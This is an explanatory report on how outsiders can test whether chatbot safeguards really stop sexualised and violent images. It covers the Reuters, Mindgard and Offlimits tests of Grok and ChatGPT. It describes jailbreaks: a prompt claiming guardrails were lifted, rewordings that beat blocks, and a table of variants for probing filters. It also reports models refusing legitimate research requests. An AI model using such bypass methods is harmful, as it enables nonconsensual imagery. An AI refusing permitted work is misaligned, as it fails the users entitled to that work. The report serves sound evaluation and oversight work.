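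A tester who can control the temperature should keep the setting that ordinary users get. Setting it to zero makes results more repeatable, but the chatbot then behaves differently from the one people use.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The tester should write down what counts as a failure before sending the first prompt, because choosing the rule after seeing the pictures can determine the conclusion, perhaps without the tester noticing. In the Reuters tests, grading a few borderline pictures differently could have changed the result. If graders had passed two more pictures in the first batch and failed two more in the second, the fall in the failure rate would have shrunk from 14 points to 6. The opposite changes would have increased it to 23 points, enough to be statistically significant.

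The rule for counting a failure has to match the harm that people complained about and the promise the company made. A rule that counts only nudity is precise and easy to apply, but Grok didn't produce full nudity in the Reuters tests, so its failure rate would have been zero in both batches. For edits like these, the rule might instead count any picture that shows a recognisable person in underwear, in swimwear or in a sexual pose when the original photo didn't. Testers also need to decide how to count partial results, such as a picture in which the chatbot adds the requested bikini but changes the face.

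Poor scoring rules have badly distorted tests of text safeguards. A popular shortcut counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a safeguard failure. Nguyen and colleagues used it to score attacks that translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and it gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. A grading model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. The researchers also read 50 of the final answers from one model, and 31 merely translated the request back into English.

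Testers should also check the prompts against the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A chatbot that answers prompts that the rule allows hasn't failed, so a company would be right to leave that behavior unchanged, and a retest that included those prompts would overstate the remaining failure rate.

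### Two graders who don't know the date

Graders who know that a picture was made after the fix may judge it more kindly, or more harshly if they distrust the company. To prevent this, someone other than the graders should remove the dates and shuffle the pictures from before and after the fix together. Two people then grade every picture separately, and a third settles their disagreements. Hiding the dates works less well if the company has also changed the image generator, since the graders may recognise the new style.

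The tester should report how often the two graders agreed before their disagreements were resolved. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the graders are. Two grading models in Larsen's study agreed on 89.1% of answers, but most of the answers were refusals, so two graders who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 71%. Corrected for chance, the grading models' agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Switching from one grading model to the other changed the share of one tested model's prompts with inconsistent results from 27% to 32%.

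Software may be the only practical grader for a large test, but using the same software before and after a fix doesn't always make the comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail exactly half the time. A grader judges 80% of each system's results correctly, but its mistakes differ. It catches 76% of the real failures and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless results for one system, compared with 90% and 30% for the other. The measured failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%. This 14-point gap between two equally unsafe systems happens to be the same size as the fall in the Reuters tests.

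A fix can easily cause such a shift. If a repaired chatbot makes subtler pictures or surrounds its answers with warnings, the grader may miss a larger share of failures than before. The measured failure rate would then fall further than the true rate.

To correct for this, people need to grade a random sample of results from each batch, including ones the software didn't flag. This gives the share of real failures that the software catches and the share of harmless results that it wrongly flags. The tester subtracts the second share from the measured failure rate, then divides by the first share minus the second. In the example, (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) both give 50%, the true rate. The tester also has to include the human-graded sample's margin of error in the final result.

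### Refusals, errors and harmless requests

Across the two Reuters batches, 24 prompts didn't produce a sexualised picture, but Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate for only seven of them. The other results included no response, generic errors and pictures of somebody else, some of which may have been technical faults.

Suppose six of the 14 prompts that produced no sexualised picture in the second batch had reached an overloaded server, and none had in the first. Without those six, the second failure rate would be 29 out of 37, or 78%, and most of the improvement would disappear. Testers should therefore count explicit refusals, harmless substitutes, errors and missing replies separately. They should also decide in advance when to resend prompts that got errors, because resending only some of them would bias the result.

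Harmless control prompts help explain the unclear cases. In a test like Reuters', the tester could use the same photographs and ask Grok to change the background or add a winter coat. The tester could mix these requests with the others, sending them at the same times and from the same accounts. The written policy must clearly allow the controls, so an edit that puts the tester in a swimsuit wouldn't qualify under X's January rule.

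With enough controls, the test can also show whether the fix blocks more harmless requests. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in those blocked takes about 140 controls in each batch, the same number needed to detect the 14-point fall. Suppose the share of winter-coat requests that Grok carried out had fallen from 95% to about 78%, the same proportional drop as for sexualised requests. The likelier explanation would then be that Grok had become less reliable or was refusing more edits of every kind.

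## Testing beyond the reported prompt

Sending the reported request a hundred times gives a precise failure rate for that request only. This is a weak test of a fix, because a company can pass it by blocking the reported wording, and anyone who wants the prohibited result can reword the request.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) shows that testing a single wording can miss failures. In more than 3,200 runs, it gave two GPT-4-series models slightly altered versions of requests they had refused, keeping the meaning the same. Both models refused over 94% of the time, but for about a third of the original requests, at least one altered version got an answer, often a partial one. The study is exploratory and the models are old. The one-third figure also depends on how many versions of each request the models received.

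The reported request still belongs in the test, because a fix that fails on it has not solved the problem. Such failures happen in ordinary software. *X.js* (2026), a study of security faults in JavaScript packages, re-ran known attacks on the versions that public advisories listed as repaired. For 94 advisories, the attack still worked. Some of these advisories may contain clerical errors, such as a wrong version number, but two attacks also worked on the newest releases of their packages, which people were downloading more than 980,000 and 500,000 times a week.

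### The Mindgard case

In early May 2026 Mindgard, the British firm behind the violent ChatGPT pictures described earlier, investigated a prompt that was spreading online because it produced funny images. By changing a word or two, its researchers got graphic violent and sexual pictures without asking for either subject. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that the instruction looked perfectly innocent. But Mindgard's July blog post, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, says the prompt included a claim that the model's guardrails had been lifted, so it was less innocent than Garraghan suggested.

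Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of the BBC's article, reports that Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. In June the BBC contacted OpenAI, which replied that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". With further small changes, the prompt still produced prohibited pictures. Mindgard's July post reports the same result from a follow-up audit.

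Something similar had already happened with another method, which put real people's faces into nude pictures. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that on 1 January the firm found a way to make sexualised images of real people, and that it told OpenAI on 28 January. OpenAI said it had fixed the face-swapping problem, but in June the researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made by a different route.

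OpenAI's statement about the May prompt may well have been true. OpenAI claimed safeguards against a "type of prompt" but didn't define how different a prompt has to be to count as another type. It also told the BBC that it has several layers of image protection and combines automated systems with human review. Mindgard, guessing from outside the company, concluded that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" and hadn't changed the model's underlying tendency. The BBC understood that OpenAI was also adding protections to discourage the model from making images in response to the prompt.

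Mindgard found on 11 June that the prompt also worked on Grok. It reported this to xAI's safety address the next day, got another automated reply and went public on 14 July. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and supplied a video of the prompt working that weekend. Although both accounts can be true, Mindgard hasn't published how many attempts it made on either chatbot, so its work shows that the failures persisted, but not how common they were. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, didn't respond to Axios.

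Mindgard sells this kind of testing and its post recommends that organisations buy it, so the firm benefits when a fix looks inadequate. The BBC saw how the prompt worked and some of the pictures, which is good evidence that Mindgard didn't invent the problem. An independent test with counts would be better evidence.

Nobody appears to have published a retest on later models. The BBC's article was about GPT-5.4, which it called the latest public version, although InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) called it the second most recent. OpenAI has since released two new image models, in September and November. Whether the prompt works on them is an open question, which someone with a ChatGPT account and a tolerance for disturbing images could answer in an afternoon.

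### Changing one thing at a time

A good set of variants starts from a recorded failure that clearly broke the rules. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of failures for testing repairs to language models, includes a request only if a model gave usable harmful help in response. It excludes vague or borderline answers because they make it hard to tell whether a repair has removed the behaviour.

The tester then changes one feature of the request and leaves everything else alone. If the chatbot refuses the original but carries out the variant, the changed feature is the likely reason, once enough repeats have ruled out chance. For edits like Grok's, the features worth changing are these:

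| Feature | Example of a change | What a new failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Beachwear" for "bikini" | The company blocked a word |
| Language | Portuguese for English | The classifier saw few examples in that language |
| Number of messages | Two small edits for one large one | The safeguard scores each message alone |
| Person shown | A man for a woman | The safeguard covers only some people |
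| Output | A video for a still | Nobody extended the check to video |
| Account | Free for paid, or another registered age | Settings differ between accounts |
| Surface | The website for the public account on X | The company changed only one surface |
| Country | Brazil for Britain | The company applied the rule only where the law required it |
| Date | A month later | Something has changed since the fix |

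All the photographs should still show consenting adults. A fluent speaker should check each translation, and every variant should seek the same prohibited result.

Journalists found two of Grok's gaps this way. In January, The Guardian changed the output by asking Grok for videos after X had announced a block on similar edits to still images. In early February, The Verge changed the person in the photos. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that a Verge journalist uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so for free in its app, in the chatbot interface on X and on its website, which didn't ask him to create an account. It also put him in bikinis and sexual poses, and "rarely resisted", though it sometimes blurred the result.

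X's block of 14 January covered only Grok's public account, and The Verge tested Grok elsewhere. The Verge's result therefore counts against the change of 20 January, which covered Grok inside X and on the website. The journalist had consented to edits of his own photos, which xAI could raise as an objection, but the website had no way to verify his consent because it did not identify him.

The evidence that Grok treated women differently is weaker. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) reports that Grok appeared to have stopped undressing women "in some cases", and Engadget qualifies the claim with "maybe" twice. A tester could settle the question by sending identical requests with photos of consenting men and women, on the same day and through the same interfaces.

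### A grid of 24, and one of 8,640

Changing one feature at a time can miss failures that occur only when two features change together. For example, Grok might refuse to make a still picture of a man or a video of a woman, but make a video of a man.

Testing every combination solves this if there are only a few. With three wordings, two kinds of person, two outputs and two surfaces, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. But five wordings, four kinds of person, three languages, three surfaces, three countries, and two options for each of the other four features give 8,640 combinations, or 86,400 requests at ten tries each.

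Software testers usually handle this with *pairwise* sampling. They choose a small set of combinations in which every pair of options appears together at least once. For the grid of 24, six are enough:

| Wording | Person | Output | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Woman | Still | Public account on X |
| Reported | Man | Video | Website |
| Synonym | Woman | Video | Public account on X |
| Synonym | Man | Still | Website |
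| Description without the word | Woman | Still | Website |
| Description without the word | Man | Video | Public account on X |

Any two options from different columns, such as "man" and "video", appear together in at least one row. But pairwise sampling doesn't guarantee that every combination of three options appears. The table has no video of a woman on the website, for example, so tests based on it would miss a failure that happened only with that combination.

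For the grid of 8,640, a pairwise sample needs at least 20 combinations, because it must include each of the 20 pairings of a wording with a person. Software can usually find a set not much larger. Changing one feature at a time takes 18 combinations, including the original request. Running every combination in both sets ten times would take roughly 400 requests, which a small team can manage. When a pairwise combination fails, the tester should change its features back one at a time to find which ones matter.

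Some combinations won't be available to test. After 9 January, for example, free users couldn't request images from Grok's public account. The tester should record such combinations as unavailable, because counting them as refusals would make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

Neither set gives an overall failure rate, because the tester picked the combinations to find gaps. Estimating a rate requires a random sample of the grid, weighted toward the combinations that real users send most often. A live sample of public requests can supply those weights.

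Keeping some variants secret is also wise. If the tester gives the company the whole list, the company can block each request on it, and the next retest will be no better than repeating the original prompt. The tester could report half the variants and use the other half to check whether the fix extends to requests the company hasn't seen. A dangerous failure may justify reporting every variant, but the tester then has to write new ones before the retest.

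*P2Patch* (2026), a system that repairs security faults in software, keeps a list of attacks and never removes any. Once a repair stops the known attack, the system searches for other ways to exploit the same fault and adds any it finds to the list. It retries the original attack after every change and replays all the earlier ones at the end. It rejects the repair if any attack succeeds again or if the repair has broken something that used to work. A similar list for ChatGPT would include Mindgard's face-swapping method, the prompt from May and each variant that worked in June, and OpenAI would run all of them before announcing another fix.

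### Testing promises one by one

When a company makes several promises about a product, a single verdict on the product won't show which ones it kept. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), OpenAI made at least half a dozen promises about a new mode with extra safeguards and settings for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, which had earlier tested Grok, listed its questions about the mode in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* before trying it.

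It also had a baseline. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), its testers had sent ChatGPT a large set of prompts from teenage accounts between 13 July and 17 August. From 25 August to 28 September they sent the same prompts to the new mode, bringing the total to more than 4,000. These are some of the results:

| Promise | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse romantic and sexual role-play | Role-play requests before and after the launch | Refused all of them in both periods |
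| Alert linked parents in some high-risk situations | Explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts | No alerts |
| Steer homework shortcuts towards a tutoring mode | 80 assignments | A reminder usually appeared, but ChatGPT completed all 80 |
| Avoid implying that it has feelings | 168 prompts, each on two accounts | Mostly the same answers as before the launch |
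| Encourage breaks | Nearly 2,000 prompts | Two reminders |
| Move under-18s into the new mode automatically | About 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds | No account moved, even when testers said they were 13 |

The role-play result is a success, but it also depended on wording. ChatGPT turned down a user who wanted to kiss it, yet answered as a partner when asked whether it was cheating.

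OpenAI disputed much of this. In its statement to Marketplace for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active. Parent and teenage accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. OpenAI added this requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the draft report. Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. No account in either group produced an alert, so the delay can't explain all the missing alerts. The report doesn't give the number of accounts in each group, so readers can't tell how many of the missing alerts the delay might explain.

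Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, because the only four it received came from accounts that had discussed sensitive subjects for weeks. This may be right, but those accounts had also been linked for longer and appear to have been paid, while the new ones were free. Testing new paid accounts and old free ones, all linked for at least a day, would separate these explanations. Half of the test characters had eating disorders, and OpenAI didn't switch on alerts for eating disorders until 10 September, so earlier conversations in the role of those characters couldn't have triggered one. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the testers had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched.

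Other disagreements were about what OpenAI had promised. Parents can set "Study Hours", during which new chats open in the tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short tag from the message. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI said this is intentional. The announcement described the mode as "on by default" during those hours, which doesn't mean locked, although many parents would probably expect a lock. OpenAI also told Fried that its software can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age. The seven-day test was therefore too short to show that the feature never works, though a 13-year-old could spend those two weeks with weaker protection.

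The before-and-after figures for users in crisis are the most worrying. Psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a referral to some source of help. The share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Hotline referrals changed much more on some topics, falling from 63% to 3% on depression and rising from 4% to 58% on drug and alcohol use.

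OpenAI says its own larger-scale data shows under-18s seeing more hotline information over the period, though Fried gives no figures. OpenAI's data and the test results could both be right, because real teenagers ask a different mix of questions from the one in the test. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new mode may not have caused the differences. The group also didn't measure how often its graders agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that the group receives funding from OpenAI, which makes it hard to dismiss the report as hostile to the company.

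### How long a pass lasts

A safeguard that passes every variant in March could fail them in May, because companies change models and filters without announcing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name on the API. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can put a new version behind the same name, so an outside developer who wrote "same model" in the test record could be wrong.

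Some apparent drift is only noise. The same paper cites earlier research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a single version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. Before the first comparison, a tester should therefore run the whole set twice on the same day to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, found that models from one family behave alike over several generations, and argues that a test of one model is a reasonable guide to others in its family. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. But these results come from small open models and one set of prompts about hate speech. An average can also stay level while a model starts or stops answering particular requests, and a company's fix usually concerns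 particular requests.

A practical schedule would be to send the reported request and its single-change variants every week, and to run the larger sample whenever the company releases a new model or the weekly results change. OpenAI released three image models in 2026, in April, September and November, so a tester who checked its image safeguards in April would have had to run the larger sample twice more that year.

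### Harmless requests for every variant

Drift can also make a chatbot refuse too much. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent 141 identical prompts about biological research to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that the previous version had usually answered, and no prompt changed in the other direction. The extra refusals affected legitimate research and did not improve the detection of harmful requests, so a test made up only of harmful prompts would have missed the problem.

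Refusals can also inflate a safety score, as they could in Cisco's tests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases of several models and placed refusals in the lowest category of its harm scale. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than the older ones, but you would have to read their answers to tell whether that made them more dangerous or just more useful.

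Harmless controls can reveal what a fix actually blocks if each one matches a prohibited variant in everything except the edit itself. Suppose a chatbot now refuses 98% of requests to undress women. If it also refuses 60% of background changes to women's photos but only 3% of those to men's, the company has mostly blocked edits of women, and a woman who wants a plain background for her CV photo pays for it. (These figures are invented.)

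In the Mindgard case, a retest should include the joke prompt that people were originally sharing, which is the obvious harmless counterpart to the reported prompt. If OpenAI's protections discourage the model from making any image in response to such prompts, the joke may have stopped working too.

Safeguards can also overreact without refusing anything. Common Sense Media's prompts included 30 about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The experts judged that none of these needed crisis resources, but ChatGPT offered crisis resources in 27 cases. If OpenAI responded to the report by adding a hotline number to every answer, ChatGPT would get a perfect hotline score on the 201 crisis prompts. Testers could detect the indiscriminate change only by including prompts that don't need a hotline, like the 30 about ADHD.

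## Who may test, and who decides that a fix is adequate

Anyone with an account and a photograph of a consenting adult can test whether a chatbot still undresses people. But someone who tests whether it still sexualises children may commit a crime if it produces such a picture. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the most serious failures, and a company may cite the same legal risk as its reason for not checking them itself.

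### Permission to test

In Britain it is illegal to create, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including images made with AI, according to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* traces this to a 1994 amendment that extended the law to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. Drawings and other less realistic pictures can fall under a separate 2009 law. One solicitor told Mondaq that it may be unclear which law covers a picture that is highly realistic but still recognisably artificial. A tester who creates such a picture could face charges under either law.

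A tester also can't know beforehand whether a chatbot will return an illegal picture. Even if it refuses all 100 prohibited requests and the tester receives no such picture, a prosecutor might treat the requests as attempts. If one request succeeds, the tester possesses an illegal picture and has a strong reason not to report it. Published tests will therefore tend to understate how often filters fail this way.

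In November 2025, the British government announced in its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers. These testers could then check models before release, although some campaigners wanted the government to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the plan included a group to work on preventing leaks and supporting the people who have to look at the results. Lord Hanson, the minister responsible, told the opposition that the scheme also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

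The scheme became law on 29 April 2026, but that didn't authorise anyone to start testing. The factsheet describes the "Technology Testing Defence" as a power for a minister to permit testing. The minister must do this through regulations approved by Parliament. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that only certain parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. By early December no regulations naming testers appeared to have been published, so a charity that relied on the announcement of November 2025 could still have been breaking the law a year later. The power also doesn't oblige companies to give testers access.

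*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines for investigators how American and British law differ on AI images of children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children, where no real child was involved and the image wasn't obscene. Federal law still covers obscene pictures of invented children and pictures altered to show an identifiable real child, such as an edited photograph. A tester can't rely on getting only lawful images. People who possess one or two illegal images and promptly destroy or report them have a narrow defence, but it would be little use to someone planning 300 trials. An American tester should assume that good intentions are no exemption and get legal advice before starting.

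Some testing is possible without making new pictures. A company can disconnect the image generator, send prohibited requests to the text check alone, and count how many it lets through. An organisation that is already allowed to hold abuse images, such as a hotline, can run them through the check on finished pictures. These tests would find a badly placed threshold or a missing category, but they wouldn't show how often a picture gets past the whole system.

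Even a test with consenting adults has legal risks. Most companies' terms of use forbid bypassing their safeguards, so a company can close a tester's account or sue, as Musk did over CCDH's research. Software companies dealt with a similar problem by offering a *safe harbour*, a written promise not to take action against people who look for security faults in good faith and follow set rules. For a chatbot, the rules might require testers to use only photographs of people who have agreed, keep the results private and report failures promptly. A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, so testing for CSAM still needs a change in the law.

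The other half of the proposal is a standard report that goes to a named person, who has to reply by a set date. Mindgard sent its findings to two companies and got two automated replies. The report would include the record described earlier and the rule the tester thinks the chatbot broke. The tester should also note whether the same request works on other companies' products, as Mindgard's did, so that those companies hear about it too.

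### Offlimits against xAI and X

The best public record of a dispute about whether a chatbot had been fixed comes from the Netherlands, where Offlimits, a foundation that works against online sexual abuse, took xAI and two X companies to court over Grok. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) sets out what each side claimed and tested. The English text is a machine translation with some errors. For example, one heading refers to "sufficient funds" where the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), refers to sufficient grounds.

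On 4 February Offlimits wrote to the companies and demanded that they stop Grok from undressing people without their consent and from producing child abuse material. The companies did not answer. On 19 February Offlimits applied for summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge can issue a temporary order without a full trial. The court set a hearing for 12 March.

The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's current image functions permitted either kind of picture, and they listed the safeguards added in January. They defined "Grok" as the Grok feature inside X, the chatbot on grok.com, and Grok's public account on X. This definition left out the separate phone app, so the denial didn't cover every way of reaching Grok.

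The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its own tests had still produced such pictures, but gave no details. The lawyers wrote again the same day to complain that they couldn't check this. They asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, so that their clients could investigate immediately and add safeguards if necessary.

After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again. It uploaded a photograph of a real man and got a video of him undressing. It also got pictures of an invented girl who, Offlimits said, was about 14. On 11 March it sent the companies examples and said that both free and paid accounts could still make illegal pictures and that Grok did not check consent or age.

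At the hearing the next day, the companies said that they had repeated Offlimits's prompts and that the Grok feature inside X had refused them. They also said they had not tested prompts that gave an age under 18, because such prompts are prohibited.

Grok might have refused the prompts by chance that day, xAI might have blocked those prompts after receiving them, or the companies might have tested a different interface from the one Offlimits used. The judgment reports refusals only from the feature inside X, describes Offlimits's video only as made "on Grok", and gives no number of attempts for either side. Offlimits could therefore be right despite the refusals, but its results don't show how often Grok failed.

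### "Impossible", but without a guarantee

The judge ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. Both sides agreed that Grok shouldn't make these pictures, so the main question was whether the companies had done enough to stop it.

The judge first pointed to problems in the companies' own account. They had argued that Grok could no longer generate child abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The second claim is correct because every safeguard misses something, so the first can't be true. The judge also saw no reason why the January measures should cover Grok inside X and on its website but apparently not in the phone app.

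The companies had also not shown in any concrete way that their measures worked, and the video gave the judge good reason to doubt that they did. Nobody disputed that Grok had made the video without checking whether the man agreed, so it would have made the same video from a stolen photograph. The judgment doesn't say whether he had agreed, and the judge didn't treat that as decisive.

The pictures of the girl were harder to assess. One was clearly sexualised but not explicitly nude, and nobody could establish the girl's age because she wasn't a real person. The judge left open whether it was illegal and found it enough that users could evidently push at the limits. This also helped Offlimits, because a tester who persuades a court that a chatbot made illegal pictures of a child also shows that the tester asked for them. Testers therefore need legal protection before they start.

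Repeating the prompts did not remove the judge's doubts. For the reasons given earlier, a refusal of a known prompt is weak evidence that a fix works. The companies had a respectable reason for not testing any prompt that mentioned a child's age, but they couldn't claim that a result was impossible when they had avoided the requests most likely to produce it. They could have run the request filter with the generator disconnected, or told the court that they had not tested these requests.

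The judgment gives inconsistent dates for the companies' categorical denial. The statement of facts places it in the letter of 6 March, but the reasoning dates it to 9 March, the day Offlimits made the video. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, repeats the later date. The judge probably mixed up the lawyers' two letters. A three-day gap makes the contrast between the denial and the video less dramatic but changes little else, because the companies still defended the denial at the hearing on 12 March.

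The companies' wording made Offlimits' case much easier, because one video is enough to disprove "impossible". The same video would have been very weak evidence against a claim such as "in 3,000 trials on these four surfaces, fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests produced a prohibited picture". To challenge that claim, Offlimits would have needed a proper test of its own, or an argument that 1 in 1,000 was still too many.

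The companies also argued that users make the pictures and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful pictures, whether or not it is liable for them.

### What the order requires

The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that show people living in the Netherlands undressed without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child abuse material there. X may not offer Grok while Grok breaks either rule, although for X's American company this applies only to the rule on undressing. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million per company.

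The companies must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that they have complied and explain how. Jahangir reports that they had ten working days to do this after receiving the judgment. This requirement may be more useful than the fines for judging a fix, because a company can't meet it just by saying that it takes safety seriously.

The order sets no acceptable failure rate and no test for measuring one. The judge remarked that the companies would owe nothing if they had really made such pictures impossible, as they claimed. Since no safeguard is perfect, a strict reading of the order would put xAI in breach whenever a single request got through. If Offlimits claimed a penalty, the two sides could easily end up arguing about screenshots again.

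They might also argue about where the order applies. Offlimits (2026) reads it as a worldwide ban on the undressing feature, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live. This reading is sensible in practice, but the order protects only residents of the Netherlands. A retest should therefore use a photograph of someone who lives there, though the tester could send it from anywhere.

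No appeal, letter of compliance or penalty payment appears to be public, but that doesn't show whether the companies complied. Any letter of compliance would have gone to Offlimits, which has no obligation to publish it.

### What the regulators can demand

The Dutch judge had to rely on what the two sides chose to submit. Nobody inspected Grok's logs or ran a test under the court's supervision, so the judge expected the companies, who had the information, to prove their claim. Regulators can demand the information themselves, but they have been much slower than the Dutch court, which issued its order 35 days after Offlimits applied for it.

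Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Companies must answer its requests for information accurately, completely and on time or risk a fine, so a misleading answer to Ofcom is riskier for them than a misleading press statement.

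Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok itself in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices under its control. These tests would be close to the baseline and retest that everyone else lacked, but Ofcom's October update gives no results.

The British investigation covers X and the Grok account on it, but not the creation of pictures on Grok's own website or app. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act covers AI pictures that users share with each other, but can leave out a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom could therefore act on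 a picture once somebody posted it on X, but not on the software that made it.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case against X. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says Ofcom had found pornography that some accounts could see without proving their age. After X corrected this, Ofcom stopped pursuing the parts of the case about protecting children from pornography, without deciding whether X had broken those rules. It is still investigating X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate images and CSAM. It had not issued a provisional decision but promised another update before the end of the year.

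In the same update Ofcom reported changes to the standalone Grok service, which it couldn't formally investigate. After Ofcom raised the matter, SpaceXAI introduced restrictions in January to stop people generating or viewing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It later blocked pornographic images for people with British internet addresses. Ofcom achieved these gains without having to win a case, but its update doesn't cover how well the measures worked. Reuters and Offlimits both got prohibited pictures from Grok after the January restrictions, though neither test was limited to the standalone service in Britain. A tester should send requests from both British and foreign internet addresses, since a fix may apply in only one country.

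Ofcom has a better model in a separate dispute with X over posts that promote hatred or terrorism. In May X promised to review reports of such posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It must send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year, and Ofcom will compare them with its own tests. X's first set of figures met the targets. Ofcom was still concerned about whether X was removing the illegal posts, because the targets measure how quickly X reviews a report and not whether it reaches the right decision. A similar promise about Grok's pictures would need one target for the failure rate and another for how many harmless requests are blocked.

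On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is also asking about a risk report that X should have submitted before launching functions that critically changed those risks (Creatives Unite, *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*). It can request evidence, interview people and inspect X's precautions, and it may accept remedies that X offers (PC Gamer, *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*).

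In the legal opinion piece *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assesses Grok. One of them rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. If that reading of the law is right, the Commission should be able to establish this part of the case by reading the reports, without testing the chatbot.

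The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved an X action plan in July, but that plan seems to belong to an earlier case about transparency. The delay also puts evidence at risk, because the order to preserve X's records about Grok may not last beyond the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). Without those records, it may be impossible to reconstruct a baseline that includes private use.

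| | Amsterdam court | Ofcom | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there reasonable doubt that the safeguards work? | Did X protect people in Britain from illegal content? | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? |
| Evidence | What the two sides submit | Compulsory answers, its own tests | Preserved records, requests, interviews, inspections |
| Products covered | Grok and X | X, including Grok's account there | X, including Grok's functions there |
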